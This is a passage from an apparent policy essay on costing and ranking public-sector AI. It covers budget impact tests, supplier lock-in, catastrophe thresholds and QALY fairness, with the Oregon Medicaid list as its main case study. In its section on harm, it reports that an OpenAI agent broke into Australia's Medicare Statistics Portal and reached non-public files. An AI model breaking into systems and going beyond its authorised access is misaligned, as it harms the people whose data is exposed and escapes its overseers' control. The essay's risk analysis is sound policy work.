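Outside health, AI can raise a department's costs even if the department buys none. The National Audit Office warns that AI tools used by the public could cause surges in online submissions. Some would be legitimate claims from people who had found the forms too difficult, and others would be repetitive, low-quality or fraudulent.

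The forecast therefore has to start from what the department would spend without its own AI. Consider a benefits office that handles 100,000 claims a year at £50 each, for a total of £5 million. Claimants start using chatbots, and the number of claims rises to 130,000. If the office also buys software that cuts the full cost of each claim to £40, it spends £5.2 million. Without the software it would have spent £6.5 million, so the software saves £1.3 million even though spending is higher than last year.

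### Paying by use

The number of patients with a disease limits how much a health service can spend on a drug for it, but nothing similar limits how often staff or other software can use an AI system. If the supplier charges by use, the buyer bears the risk of heavy use, whereas a fixed fee per person leaves most of that risk with the supplier.

Uber spent its annual AI budget in four months, a rate that would have tripled its planned spending for the year, according to the business column *How To Keep AI From Breaking Your Budget* (2026). Wright (2026) explains in *Keeping AI costs in check as agentic drives spend* that bills rise, even as models get cheaper, because businesses give AI agents longer and more complicated jobs.

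The invented assistant shows how the two trends combine. If each clinician writes 4,000 notes a year and the supplier charges 25p per note, the yearly cost per clinician is £1,000, as before. Suppose the price then falls by 40%, to 15p, but the assistant also checks each note and drafts a letter to the patient, and the supplier charges 15p for each of the three jobs. The cost per clinician rises to £1,800, and the third-year bill for 120,000 clinicians rises from £120 million to £216 million.

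A contract can set a spending limit, but somebody has to decide what happens when a hospital reaches it. Doctors who use AI to write their notes can go back to typing them for the last two months of the year, but a triage service that had let its phone staff go would find it much harder to manage without AI. In Government Transformation's *NAO Digital Insights Director on the foundations for effective AI deployment*, Gallagher, the National Audit Office's digital insights director, urged public leaders to understand charging by use and the long-term costs of large rollouts.

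Fixed fees also add up across a large workforce. Ledingham and colleagues thought AI could partly take over the jobs of 392,000 civil servants. Copilot licences for all of them, at the list price of £277, would cost about £109 million a year.

### One supplier

The National Audit Office reports that Copilot is the main approved AI tool in central government and that only a few departments have approved ChatGPT Enterprise. The office also worries that suppliers, often large American companies, know much more about the technology than the officials who buy it.

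Dependence on one supplier makes a three-year forecast too optimistic, because the price may rise in the fourth year, once staff are used to the product. If switching to a rival would cost £250 per user, a hospital choosing a two-year contract would rather pay an extra £100 per user each year, or £200 in total, than switch. For 120,000 users, that increase would cost £12 million a year. Budget analysts should therefore include the cost of switching and show the effect of a price rise at renewal.

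More competition would help reduce dependence on existing suppliers. Benn (2026) reported in *Government launches £100m AI scheme to back innovation and transform public services* that the government launched £100 million of competitions in September 2026 for British AI start-ups to supply public services. The scheme's stated aims include NHS productivity and economic growth. It will reduce dependence only if departments can easily move their data and working methods to the winning products.

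NHS England is also testing a new kind of deal for medicines that could make hospitals more dependent on suppliers if officials copied it for AI. In the pilot Turner describes, a company can pay for improvements to NHS services to offset the rebate it would otherwise owe under the budget impact test. An AI supplier might be willing to pay to train staff and connect its product to patient records, since both would make it harder for the hospital to stop using the product.

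### Costs that belong to no single use

Many AI tools need the same infrastructure, such as cleaned-up data, secure computing and newer record systems. Suppose a shared data platform costs £60 million a year and supports three tools. Net of their own costs, the tools produce benefits of £30 million, £25 million and £20 million a year. No single tool would justify the platform, but together they produce £75 million, so the government should buy the platform and all three tools. If it dropped any one of them, the other two would produce less than the platform costs.

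It is better to show the platform's cost on its own line and decide on the three tools as a group. Charging the whole platform to the first tool would make that tool look unaffordable, while charging it to none of them would leave £60 million out of the forecast. If the cost were split equally, at £20 million each, the third tool would appear to add nothing, and an official might cancel it and cause the whole plan to fail.

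The national total can also hide local problems. Hill and colleagues point out that smaller hospitals with older computers may struggle to afford a system that is good value on average. If connecting the assistant costs every hospital £300,000, the cost per clinician is £100 in a hospital with 3,000 clinicians and £1,000 in one with 300.

### Does the test punish success?

When NICE's test was new, the bioethicist Annette Rid and colleagues criticised it for slowing access to expensive technologies regardless of their cost-effectiveness, according to Medical Xpress' *New 'budget impact test' an unpopular and flawed attempt* (2017). Their criticism is reasonable. A £500 treatment that gives 100,000 patients 0.05 QALYs each costs only £10,000 per QALY, but its total cost of £50 million exceeds the trigger. A £30,000 treatment that gives 1,000 patients one QALY each costs three times as much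 per QALY, but does not exceed the trigger because its total cost is £30 million. Useful AI that many people adopt would face the same problem.

Treating large bills differently does make sense, though. A health service that needs to find £10 million can cut whatever does the least good. To find £2.9 billion, it would have to cut much more valuable care, so the threshold that suits a small purchase is too generous for a very large one. The government has also said, in an answer published by Parallel Parliament, that the trigger is a chance to negotiate a lower price, not a cap on spending. Negotiation should work well for software, because one more user usually costs the supplier far less than the licence fee.

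Delay does more harm than negotiation. The tirzepatide rollout at least put the people in greatest need first, and a government could phase in an expensive AI system in the same way.

Applying the threshold to each product separately has another weakness, which matters more for AI than for medicines. Ten AI tools at £35 million a year each would cost £350 million without triggering a negotiation, and a supplier could easily stay below the threshold by selling one product as several modules. Barham notes in *Updating of England's budget impact test threshold* that total spending on branded medicines was already capped when the test began. A government that copied the test for AI would need a similar cap, such as a yearly limit on each department's total AI spending.

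### Easier to borrow than the QALY

Budget impact analysis transfers to other public services more easily than the QALY does. A court or a school can estimate a system's cost in pounds from the number of users, the price and the extra work involved, without asking the public to value anything. The £40 million trigger would need to change with the size of the budget. It is roughly 0.4% of the primary care medicines budget of about £10.4 billion, inferred from NHS England's figures. The same share of a £2 billion budget would be £8 million.

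But budget impact analysis cannot rank AI systems by how much good they do. A useless chatbot that costs £1 million would easily pass a budget test that an excellent tutor for every child might fail. Officials should first choose systems by their net benefit, then use the budget forecast to decide how quickly to introduce them and how hard to bargain over price. They should do the same for pilots, and forecast the cost of a full rollout before staff come to rely on the product.

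The NHS technology programme could use a budget impact forecast now. NHS England has published an estimate of £43 billion in benefits up to 2036, alongside a three-year budget. A year-by-year estimate of what AI notetaking and triage will cost after those three years would show how much of the future budget is already committed. Officials could also compare the forecast with the actual bill within a year of each payment, much sooner than they could find out whether a predicted gain in QALYs was real.

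## How should the risk of serious harm count in the ranking?

A product's net health benefit already includes some of the harm it does. Suppose a treatment gains 0.5 QALYs per patient before side effects. If one patient in 100 loses 10 QALYs to a side effect, the average loss is 0.1 QALYs per patient and the gain falls to 0.4. Analysts can count an AI tool's mistakes in the same way. In NICE's fracture assessment, false alarms were enough to give Rayvolve a negative net health benefit.

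Analysts deal with uncertainty by running the model thousands of times, each time drawing the inputs at random from plausible ranges. They report the average result and how often the product was good value. But they don't mark a product down for having a wide range of outcomes. A tool that is certain to gain 100 QALYs gets the same score as one equally likely to gain 300 or lose 100.

This is reasonable for medicines, partly because a regulator has already kept the most dangerous ones off the market. Most uses of AI have no such step. Data protection and equality law apply to a council that buys a chatbot to advise people on welfare benefits, but the council doesn't need a licence to switch it on. Officials who ranked such systems by net benefit would have to screen out the dangerous ones themselves.

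### Harm that an appraisal would miss

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into the Australian government's Medicare Statistics Portal, which holds data on the country's public health insurance. It reached both public and non-public files, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). The government did not learn of the breach until September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that three other government systems may also have been compromised.

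An appraisal of Medicare's own software would not have considered this agent, because Medicare had not bought it. NICE counts health effects on patients and, where relevant, their carers. A government that assessed AI in the same way would miss harm from other people's systems and harm its own systems did to outsiders. Health economists have a similar problem with antibiotics, because each prescription adds to drug resistance in patients the appraisal does not cover.

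The breach would also count for very little in QALYs. If nobody's health suffered, the loss would be zero, and the EQ-5D has no question about privacy. An analyst could ask people what they would pay to keep their records private. If a million people each said £10, the loss would be £10 million. But this method treats privacy as something a department may take away whenever the benefits are large enough, and people usually think of a right as protection against that. The same difficulty arises when a system denies someone an explanation or a hearing.

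Shared models create another kind of harm. Suppose 200 hospitals each use an AI triage tool with a 1% yearly chance of a failure in which patients lose 100 QALYs. The expected loss is 200 QALYs a year. If the hospitals use unrelated tools, about two will fail in a typical year, and the chance of ten or more failing is roughly 1 in 25,000. If every tool runs on the same model and they all fail together, there is a 1% chance each year of losing 20,000 QALYs at once.

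The expected loss is still 200 QALYs, so net health benefit is the same in both cases. In practice the shared model is worse, because patients can go to another hospital when one hospital's tool fails but not when they all fail at once. If that doubled the harm at each hospital, the expected loss would rise to 400 QALYs. An analyst who appraised only one hospital's purchase would miss this additional harm.

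### One chance in ten thousand

Rare disasters are the hardest harms to include. A hypothetical triage agent directs patients across the whole NHS without a person checking. It gains 300 QALYs a year, but each year it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster that loses a million QALYs (about 50,000 deaths, at 20 QALYs per death). The expected loss is 100 QALYs a year, the same as for a tool that makes 1,000 patients lose a tenth of a QALY each, every year.

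A hospital could count those 1,000 patients and correct the estimate within a year. Nobody can check the 1 in 10,000 figure, and other guesses would be just as easy to defend.

| Yearly chance of disaster | Expected loss (QALYs a year) | Net gain (QALYs a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 299 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 290 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 200 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | −700 |

If an official thought all four probabilities equally plausible, the average expected loss would be 278 QALYs and the agent would still come out slightly ahead. But 90% of that loss comes from the last row, so the decision depends on how much weight the official gives the most pessimistic guess. Experience wouldn't settle the matter either, because even if the true chance were 1 in 1,000 a year, there would be a 99% chance of ten years passing without a disaster.

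The case for using the expected value is still good. People who die in a disaster matter as much as people who die one at a time, and an official who gave disasters double weight could choose a system that kills more people on average because those deaths happen separately. At the middle estimate, refusing the agent gives up 200 QALYs a year.

The case is weaker when the loss is too large to make up later. A health service makes thousands of decisions, so products that do worse than expected tend to be offset by others that do better. But the triage agent would have to run for more than 3,000 years to make up for a single disaster.

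### A ceiling on risk

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain, sets limits on risk before it weighs costs and benefits. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), which HSE still presented as its decision-making process in 2024, divides risks into three regions. HSE considers risks in the top region unacceptable whatever the benefits, barring exceptional reasons, and regards those in the bottom region as broadly acceptable. People may run a risk in the middle region for the sake of its benefits if those responsible keep it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

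For deaths, HSE suggests these boundaries:

- A yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 is the most that workers should normally face.
- The limit is 1 in 10,000 for members of the public on whom somebody else imposes the risk.
- Below 1 in a million, the risk is broadly acceptable.
- An accident at a major industrial site that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its chance is above 1 in 5,000 a year.

HSE defends the mixture by citing the problems with simpler rules. Pure cost-benefit analysis sets no upper limit on the risk any one person can face. Absolute protection for everyone tends to make regulators focus on unrealistic worst cases and require safety measures that cost far too much for what they achieve.

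The triage agent would pass the limits for individuals. Spread across the British population, even a 1 in 1,000 chance of 50,000 deaths gives each person a yearly risk below 1 in a million, which HSE would call broadly acceptable. Only the limit on large accidents could rule it out. Safety engineers often extend that limit by lowering the permitted chance in proportion to the number of deaths, which gives 1 in 5 million for 50,000 deaths. The agent would then fail in every row of the table, including the first, where it gains 300 QALYs a year for an expected loss of one.

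That seems too strict, but HSE never meant the figure for this purpose. It comes from the risk that ministers were prepared to tolerate around the industrial plants at Canvey Island, and HSE warns that it may not suit other kinds of hazard. The safety consultants Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues write in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* that even industrial firms often get such targets wrong.

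A government would need to set its own limits for AI. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) reports that no major jurisdiction has publicly set an acceptable failure rate for high-risk AI, whereas aviation has long had a standard of one in a billion. The paper calls for public deliberation on the figures, since uses such as emergency triage have no accident record to base them on.

The middle region causes a different problem for a public buyer. Suppose a safeguard costs £1.5 million a year and halves the 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, which saves 50 expected QALYs. HSE values safety at roughly what people would pay for it. At the Treasury's £70,000 per QALY, the safeguard is worth £3.5 million, so a company would have to install it. HSE would require it even if it cost somewhat more than it was worth, because a company can refuse only when the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.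 But the NHS could produce QALYs through other care at £15,000 each, so the same £1.5 million would produce 100 QALYs, twice as many as the safeguard saves.

HSE says that when it considers a railway company's safety spending, it cannot ask whether the money would do more good in the NHS, because that is for the government to decide. This makes sense when a company's owners or customers pay. When the NHS pays for a safeguard, the money comes out of patient care, so applying the ALARP test could lead to a greater loss of health than it prevents. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025) includes the benefits of using a complex model when it weighs the model's risks, but a public buyer would also have to include the opportunity cost of the safeguards.

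### Planning for the worst case

A more cautious rule, which economists call maximin, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. But the legal scholar Cass Sunstein points out that every option usually carries risks. Banning the triage agent would prevent the disaster it could cause, but patients would wait longer and some of them would die.

In *Maximin* (2020), Sunstein nevertheless argues that the rule can be sensible in a narrow set of cases, where the worst outcome would be catastrophic, nobody can put a probability on it, and avoiding it does not mean giving up too much. Suppose a second triage system gains 280 QALYs a year and cannot cause the disaster. Choosing it over the agent gives up 20 QALYs a year, which seems reasonable to avoid the disaster. If the only alternative gained nothing, avoiding the disaster would mean losing 300 QALYs a year.

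Maximin is most useful for choosing between rival designs that do the same job. It would be a poor way to rank a list of deployments, because it ignores how likely the worst outcome is and how much good each system does the rest of the time.

### Fat tails

The economist Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that cost-benefit analysis can break down when catastrophes are possible. He was writing about global warming, but the reasoning is general and depends on how quickly disasters become less likely as they get bigger.

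Suppose an AI system has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a loss of 1,000 QALYs, and each tenfold increase in the loss makes it 100 times less likely. The expected losses are 100 QALYs, 10, 1 and so on, which add up to about 111. If each tenfold increase instead makes the loss only ten times less likely, a pattern statisticians call a fat tail, every size of disaster adds another 100 expected QALYs, and the total keeps growing for as long as the analyst adds larger disasters.

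Weitzman showed that ignorance alone can produce fat tails. People who have little data about a system do not know how variable its effects are, and accounting for this uncertainty raises the probability they assign to extreme outcomes. He also assumed that the harm from each further loss of income grows without limit as people approach having nothing. Together, these imply that the expected loss from catastrophe is infinite and that society should pay almost anything to avoid it.

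His critics mostly attack the second assumption. William Nordhaus objected that it implies people would give up nearly everything to remove a tiny risk, which they don't. Robert Pindyck showed that if the possible loss is capped, a fat tail need not justify more spending than a thin one. In the example above, capping the loss at a billion QALYs gives an expected loss of 700 QALYs. Weitzman accepted that a cap makes the answer finite, but replied that it then depends heavily on where the analyst sets the cap.

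The critics are right that treating a loss as infinite doesn't help rank systems, because every system with any chance of causing one would tie for last place. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes the same difficulty in safety engineering, where even a negligible chance of an existential catastrophe seems to have infinite severity, and turns to ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") to get around it.

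Weitzman's argument does suggest checking whether the damage has a natural limit. If fracture software failed everywhere for a month, staff would go back to reading X-rays unaided and would miss some fractures the software might have helped them catch. The damage from an agent that can act on other people's computers has no obvious limit, as the Medicare breach showed on a small scale. Officials can restrict what a system can access without first agreeing on how likely it is to go wrong.

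### How much is it worth spending on catastrophe?

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies ordinary economics to the risk that AI causes human extinction. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US output per person, about $85,000.

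How much to spend also depends on whether the spending works. In Jones's main case, people face a single 1% chance of extinction, after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. That result gives no weight to future generations. When Jones counted one future generation the size of today's population, the best level of spending rose to 29.5% of GDP.

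He then ran the model 10 million times with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending and the value of life. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. But in a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was so small or so hard to reduce that even the first dollar would have bought less than a dollar's worth of safety. It would also be zero in the main case if the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%.

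In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, the economist Danial Lashkari called Jones's paper admirably bold and stressed the huge uncertainty about its inputs, but did not think a lack of data was a reason to abandon the problem. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, reach a similar conclusion to Jones by similar reasoning. They argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending on preventing catastrophes, and that governments should not justify this spending by appealing to the interests of future generations, because that argument would also justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now.

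Jones's result is a reason to fund safety research and oversight. It is much less useful for ranking deployments, because nobody could measure how much a hospital notetaker changes the chance of extinction. That risk comes mainly from how capable the underlying models are and how well their developers control them, so governments need to deal with it there.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that 27 countries, the EU and 16 AI companies signed statements on severe risks at a summit in Seoul. Companies have since published capability thresholds at which they would have to take measures such as pausing deployment. But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that these thresholds are based on what a model can do, which is used as a proxy for risk. Unlike HSE's thresholds, they do not directly limit the likelihood or severity of harm.

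### Laws that sort AI by risk

Several governments already sort uses of AI by how much harm they could do. The European Commission's *AI Act* describes the four levels of risk in the EU law. The law bans nine practices, including social scoring and, since this month, apps that create sexual images of people without their consent. It permits high-risk uses, such as scoring exams, sifting CVs or deciding who gets a loan, if providers and users meet certain requirements. Most other systems face light duties or none.

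The bans apply, but most of the high-risk rules do not yet. The EU has postponed them to December 2027 for uses like those above, and to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. One reason, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), is that the standards bodies missed two deadlines for the technical standards that companies would follow. They had published one standard by October 2026. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the delay gives the EU more time but does not fix a law that demands too much.

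American federal agencies must apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The safeguards include testing, monitoring and a way to appeal. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the system. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* found mixed results among 28 agencies. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported compliance for 90 systems, while other agencies missed the deadline. The Department of Energy reclassified two versions of Copilot as not high-impact, which exempted them.

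Which uses count as high-impact therefore matters a great deal. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that the Small Business Administration had listed no high-impact uses, and that its inspector general called for better classification in September. A month earlier, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), the government's personnel agency had advised that AI which supports the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the category. The EU, by contrast, classes software that sorts CVs as high-risk.

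Canadian federal departments complete a scored questionnaire, the algorithmic impact assessment, before they automate decisions about people. The score places a system at one of four levels, and at the upper two a person has to make the final decision. Safeguards lower the score, so adding them can sometimes bring a system down a level. In 2025 Canada revised the directive that requires the questionnaire, and the directive is in force.

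All three sets of rules set conditions for using a system, but they do not help officials choose between two systems that meet those conditions, even if one saves lives and the other does almost nothing. The American rules come closest to HTA, because they require agencies to describe in an impact assessment a system's expected benefit compared with their existing process. But they set no equivalent of NICE's threshold and do not rank systems.

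### A gate, then a ranking

A government could combine the two approaches by first rejecting any system that broke a limit on serious harm or violated basic rights, then ranking the rest by net benefit. Health care already works roughly like this, with a regulator licensing a drug before NICE appraises it.

Suppose the limit is a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of losing a million QALYs, judged on the highest credible estimate. The triage agent would compete with fracture software and with a version of the agent in which a nurse approves every decision. That version gains 240 QALYs a year, but the nurses cost £1.2 million, which would produce 80 QALYs if spent elsewhere.

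| Deployment | Net gain at the best estimate (QALYs a year) | Highest credible chance of disaster | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage agent acting alone | 200 | 1 in 1,000 | Rejected |
| Fracture software | 170 | None known | First |
| Triage agent with nurse approval | 160 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Second |

The unsupervised agent would rank first on expected value alone. If the government can fund only one system, by applying the gate it gives up 30 QALYs a year if the best estimate is right, and avoids a net loss of 700 a year if the pessimistic estimate is right. Officials need to agree only on whether the pessimistic estimate is credible, even if they disagree about which estimate is right. The gate also gives the supplier a reason to build the safer version, which a low ranking might not do.

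Analysts should still count ordinary harm when a system passes the gate. A system just inside the limit is much more dangerous than one well inside it, so they should subtract its expected losses in the second step. They should also include the cost of any conditions the gate imposes, as with the nurses above. Otherwise a department may promise supervision it cannot provide. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture has already described this problem with human review.

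A limit on each deployment is not enough either. A hundred systems that each just meet the limit would together have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster each year, and if they shared one model they could all fail on the same day. A central body would therefore have to keep a register of which public services depend on which model and set a limit for the model as a whole, because a department that buys a single chatbot cannot do this.

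That body should also decide which systems must pass through the gate. The American reclassifications may have been justified, but an agency that wants to keep a tool should not decide whether it is harmless. Where possible, the body should judge the existing service by the same limits, since keeping that service has risks too.

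## Is ranking by cost per QALY fair, and would AI rankings be fairer?

A limit on serious harm protects everyone from the most dangerous systems, but ranking the rest can still favour some people over others. NICE has never tried to rank all treatments against each other, but the US state of Oregon did, and its staff found no earlier attempt that they could copy.

In 1989 Oregon decided to extend Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to every legal resident below the federal poverty line. It planned to control the cost by covering fewer treatments. A commission of five doctors, a nurse, a social worker and four consumers or purchasers of care would rank treatments. Legislators would then fund them from the top of the list until the money ran out, but could not change the order.

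### Thumb-sucking and appendicitis

The commission paired each condition with a treatment and gave each pair a score:

Score = cost ÷ (gain in quality of life × years the gain lasts)

Oregon ranked treatments by cost per QALY, lowest first. Doctors estimated patients' chances of death, full health or various symptoms five years later, with and without treatment. The quality weights came from a telephone survey of 1,001 Oregonians.

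*Support for SB1508, banning Quality Adjusted Life Years in the Prioritized List* (Terdal, 2024) reproduces a 1992 evaluation by the Office of Technology Assessment, an agency that advised Congress. In one of its examples, surgery for children's chronic ear infections raised the expected quality weight from 0.72 to 0.96. The commission assumed that this gain lasted 69 years, so a $1,500 surgery produced about 16.6 QALYs at $90 each. Much of the gain came from the doctors' estimate that 15% of untreated children would die within five years, which seems far too high for an ear infection. If they had estimated that 1% would die and the other 14% would be in full health, surgery would have cost about $215 per QALY.

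The commission produced its first ranking in 1990. Cheap, effective treatments for minor problems, such as crooked teeth caused by thumb-sucking, ranked above treatments for very serious conditions (DiPrete and Coffman, *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon*). Tooth capping, for example, ranked above removing an inflamed appendix (Charlton, 2021, *Does NICE apply the rule of rescue*). The public was outraged, and every commissioner thought the result was wrong.

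In a hypothetical example, capping a tooth costs $40 and gives 0.4 QALYs, or $100 per QALY. An appendix operation costs $5,000 and gives 40 QALYs, or $125 per QALY, so it ranks lower. The same $5,000 would pay for 125 caps, which give 50 QALYs in total, but most people would still save the patient with appendicitis.

NICE would never have to choose between these two treatments, because both cost far less per QALY than its threshold and it would approve both. A full ranking forces people to defend every comparison, including many that don't affect what the state pays for.

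### The rebuilt list

The commission started again with 17 categories of care and ranked them by its own judgement after public meetings. Treatments that prevent death and bring full recovery came first, followed by maternity care. It ordered treatments within each category mainly by how much they improved health, then moved some by hand.

The Office of Technology Assessment found that the last step moved 53% of the 709 treatments by at least 25 lines, and 24% by at least 100. Cost had little effect on the final order, and more than half of the treatments that cost $40,000 or more were in the top half. The public's influence was also narrower than it looked, because about two-thirds of the people at the community meetings worked in health care.

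Legislators agreed to fund the first 587 lines, but the plan needed federal approval. In August 1992 the federal health department rejected it because it thought the list valued disabled people's lives less than other people's. This was the rebuilt list, which no longer used cost per QALY.

In its letter, which Terdal also reproduces, the department focused on the telephone survey. People without a disability consistently underrate life with one, and Oregon had noted in its own report that people who had experienced a problem thought it less severe. When the state's analysts replaced the survey's ratings with a constant, more than 120 treatments moved by at least 30 places, and one moved by 161, though the state argued that the survey had only a limited effect. The department also objected that the list covered liver transplants for most patients with cirrhosis but not for those whose cirrhosis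 came from alcohol, apparently without a medical reason.

Oregon removed the survey. DiPrete and Coffman say federal officials would accept only two objective factors, cost and whether a treatment prevents death, so the commissioners relied more on their own judgement. Their judgement brought many of the public's views back into the list, but outsiders could no longer test how much those views changed the order, as the department had done with the survey.

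The list took effect in February 1994, according to the State of Oregon's *Prioritized List Overview*. A 2006 redesign gave treatments points for suffering, lost years of healthy life and patients' vulnerability, and used cost only to break ties.

Federal rules require Oregon, by 1 January 2027, to stop using a treatment's rank to decide coverage, which has been the ranking's main purpose. The Oregon Health Authority's *Notice of Intent* (2026) explains that the list, which now has 641 lines, 470 of them funded, will instead guide decisions about whether care is medically necessary. The authority estimated that covering the extra services would raise its payments to health plans by 0.7%, so after three decades the ranking was keeping out very little expensive care.

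### Do QALYs undervalue disabled people's lives?

Suppose a drug gives two people ten more years of life each. One is in full health and gains ten QALYs, while the other has a permanent disability with a quality weight of 0.6 and gains six. At £25,000 per QALY, the drug would be worth £250,000 for the first person and £150,000 for the second.

NICE does not make this calculation for individuals, so if it approves a heart drug, a wheelchair user can have it on the same terms as anyone else. The problem arises when nearly everyone who needs a drug is disabled. A drug that lengthens the lives of people with muscular dystrophy without easing their disability looks like worse value because its patients are disabled.

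Some critics would base the weights on ratings by disabled people instead of the general public. This would probably raise the weights, but higher weights would reduce the measured value of treating a disability. A complete cure adds 0.4 QALYs a year if the weight is 0.6, but only 0.2 if it is 0.8. Drugs that extend disabled people's lives would therefore rank higher, while equipment or therapy that makes those lives easier would rank lower.

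ISPOR's *New Study Sheds Light on QALY and Disability Debate* (2026), from the professional society for health economics, reports a study that found no evidence that QALYs inherently disadvantage disabled people. Even if that is right overall, the muscular dystrophy problem remains, because the QALY calculation disadvantages disabled people whenever a treatment lengthens their lives without reducing their disability. The objection is therefore sound for those treatments, but not for QALYs in general.

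Two US laws already restrict the use of QALYs in Medicare, the federal programme mainly for older people, according to Axios' *House approves ban on disputed measure for valuing treatments* (2024). In February 2024 the House of Representatives voted 211 to 208 to extend the ban to all federal health programmes, as the Washington Examiner's *House votes to ban use of ‘quality-adjusted life years’* reported. The Biden administration opposed the bill, and a senior Democrat warned that drug companies could use it to challenge efforts to lower prices. Supporters reintroduced the ban in June 2025, but a bill tracker, Congress Docket's *Protecting Health Care for All Patients Act of 2025* (2025), showed no further action a year later. The wider ban has not become law, but the existing restrictions mean that Medicare could not simply adopt a ranking of medical AI by cost per QALY.

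### Age, need and rescue

QALYs favour younger people when a treatment saves lives. Someone who gains 50 years in full health gets five times as many QALYs as someone who gains ten, although discounting at 3.5% a year reduces the ratio to less than three.

One defence of how cost per QALY treats age is that a year counts the same at 80 as at 30. Another is that an 80-year-old has already had the years that a 30-year-old stands to lose. Both seem good enough reasons to save the younger person if a doctor can save only one. Most people are young and later old, so the rule treats whole lives fairly evenly. The same reasoning doesn't apply to lifelong disability, which only some people ever have.

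Unweighted QALYs also don't reflect who is worst off. Raising a patient's quality weight from 0.2 to 0.3 counts the same as raising it from 0.8 to 0.9. NICE partly corrects for this by giving more weight to QALYs gained by people with severe conditions, though not yet for most AI products. Benger told the Science and Technology Committee that NICE committees may also give extra weight to reducing health inequalities, as they did recently for sickle cell disease, which in Britain mainly affects Black people.

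The last main objection is that people feel a duty to save someone in immediate danger, almost regardless of cost. The ethicist Albert Jonsen called this the "rule of rescue" in 1986. *Resource allocation in the Covid-19 health crisis* (März, Holm and Schlander, 2021) describes how Hadorn used the rule to explain the reaction to Oregon's draft.

NICE says it cannot apply the rule, but Charlton argues that NICE's programme for very rare diseases has much the same effect. By 2021 the programme had appraised 13 drugs and recommended them all. The largest patient group had about 250 people, and one drug was for roughly one patient a year. At the prices the programme allows, other patients probably lose between 6 and 60 QALYs for each QALY gained.

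Defenders of rescue argue that people benefit from living in a society that tries to save lives. Critics reply that a national agency makes decisions about future patients whom nobody can identify yet. The critics have the better case, since a patient who dies because a clinic lost its funding was in as much danger as one whose story reached the newspapers.

The urge to rescue identifiable people doesn't fully explain what went wrong in Oregon, though. People can prefer treating appendicitis to treating sore teeth even when the patients are anonymous. They may doubt that relieving any number of sore teeth matters as much as saving a life, whereas anyone who adds up QALYs assumes that a large enough number does.

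### Repairing the calculation

One way to fix the disability problem is to give every added year of life the same weight, typically the average for the general population, whatever the patient's disability. If that average is 0.85, ten extra years count as 8.5 for both people in the earlier example. Improvements during years the patient would have lived anyway still count as before. But a drug that adds ten years and also relieves the disability during them scores no better than one that only adds the years. Analysts can report the result beside the ordinary QALY figure, and a committee can examine more closely any product for which the two figures differ.

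Distributional cost-effectiveness analysis deals with inequality more directly. Analysts estimate who gains from a product and who loses when it displaces other care, then compare the net effect on each group.

In an invented example, the NHS can use AI to find people with untreated high blood pressure through a phone app or local clinics. Either would cost £3 million, which would otherwise produce 200 QALYs elsewhere in the NHS at £15,000 each. Poorer people use the NHS more, so the poorer half of the population would lose 120 of those QALYs and the richer half 80.

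| | Poorer half | Richer half | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| App: QALYs gained | 100 | 260 | 360 |
| App: net gain after displaced care | −20 | +180 | +160 |
| Clinics: QALYs gained | 200 | 120 | 320 |
| Clinics: net gain after displaced care | +80 | +40 | +120 |

The app produces more health overall, so it ranks above the clinics in an ordinary appraisal, but it leaves the poorer half slightly worse off. The clinics rank higher if a QALY for the poorer half counts more than 1.4 times as much as one for the richer half. At a weight of 1.5, the clinics score 160 and the app 150.

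Full versions derive the weights from how much inequality in lifetime health the public will accept. People disagree about how much is acceptable and about which groups to compare. Dividing the population by ethnicity or region could reverse the result. Even without weights, a minister can see from the second row of the table that one choice would harm poorer patients.

### Which objections apply to AI?

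The disability and age objections apply to AI that extends lives, as they do to drugs. They mostly don't apply in courts and benefit offices, where a correct decision is worth no less to someone who is 80 or disabled. But a different measure can introduce a similar bias. If a school ranked AI tutors by the marks pupils gained, a tutor for children with severe learning disabilities would come near the bottom, however much it helped them communicate.

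The rule of rescue, which favours identifiable people, could count against AI. When software flags fractures, nobody knows which ones doctors would otherwise have missed, so the patients it helped are unlikely to campaign for it. The people an AI system harms are often easier to identify, such as a family whose benefit payments stop by mistake. A ranking that counts both groups would correct some of the imbalance.

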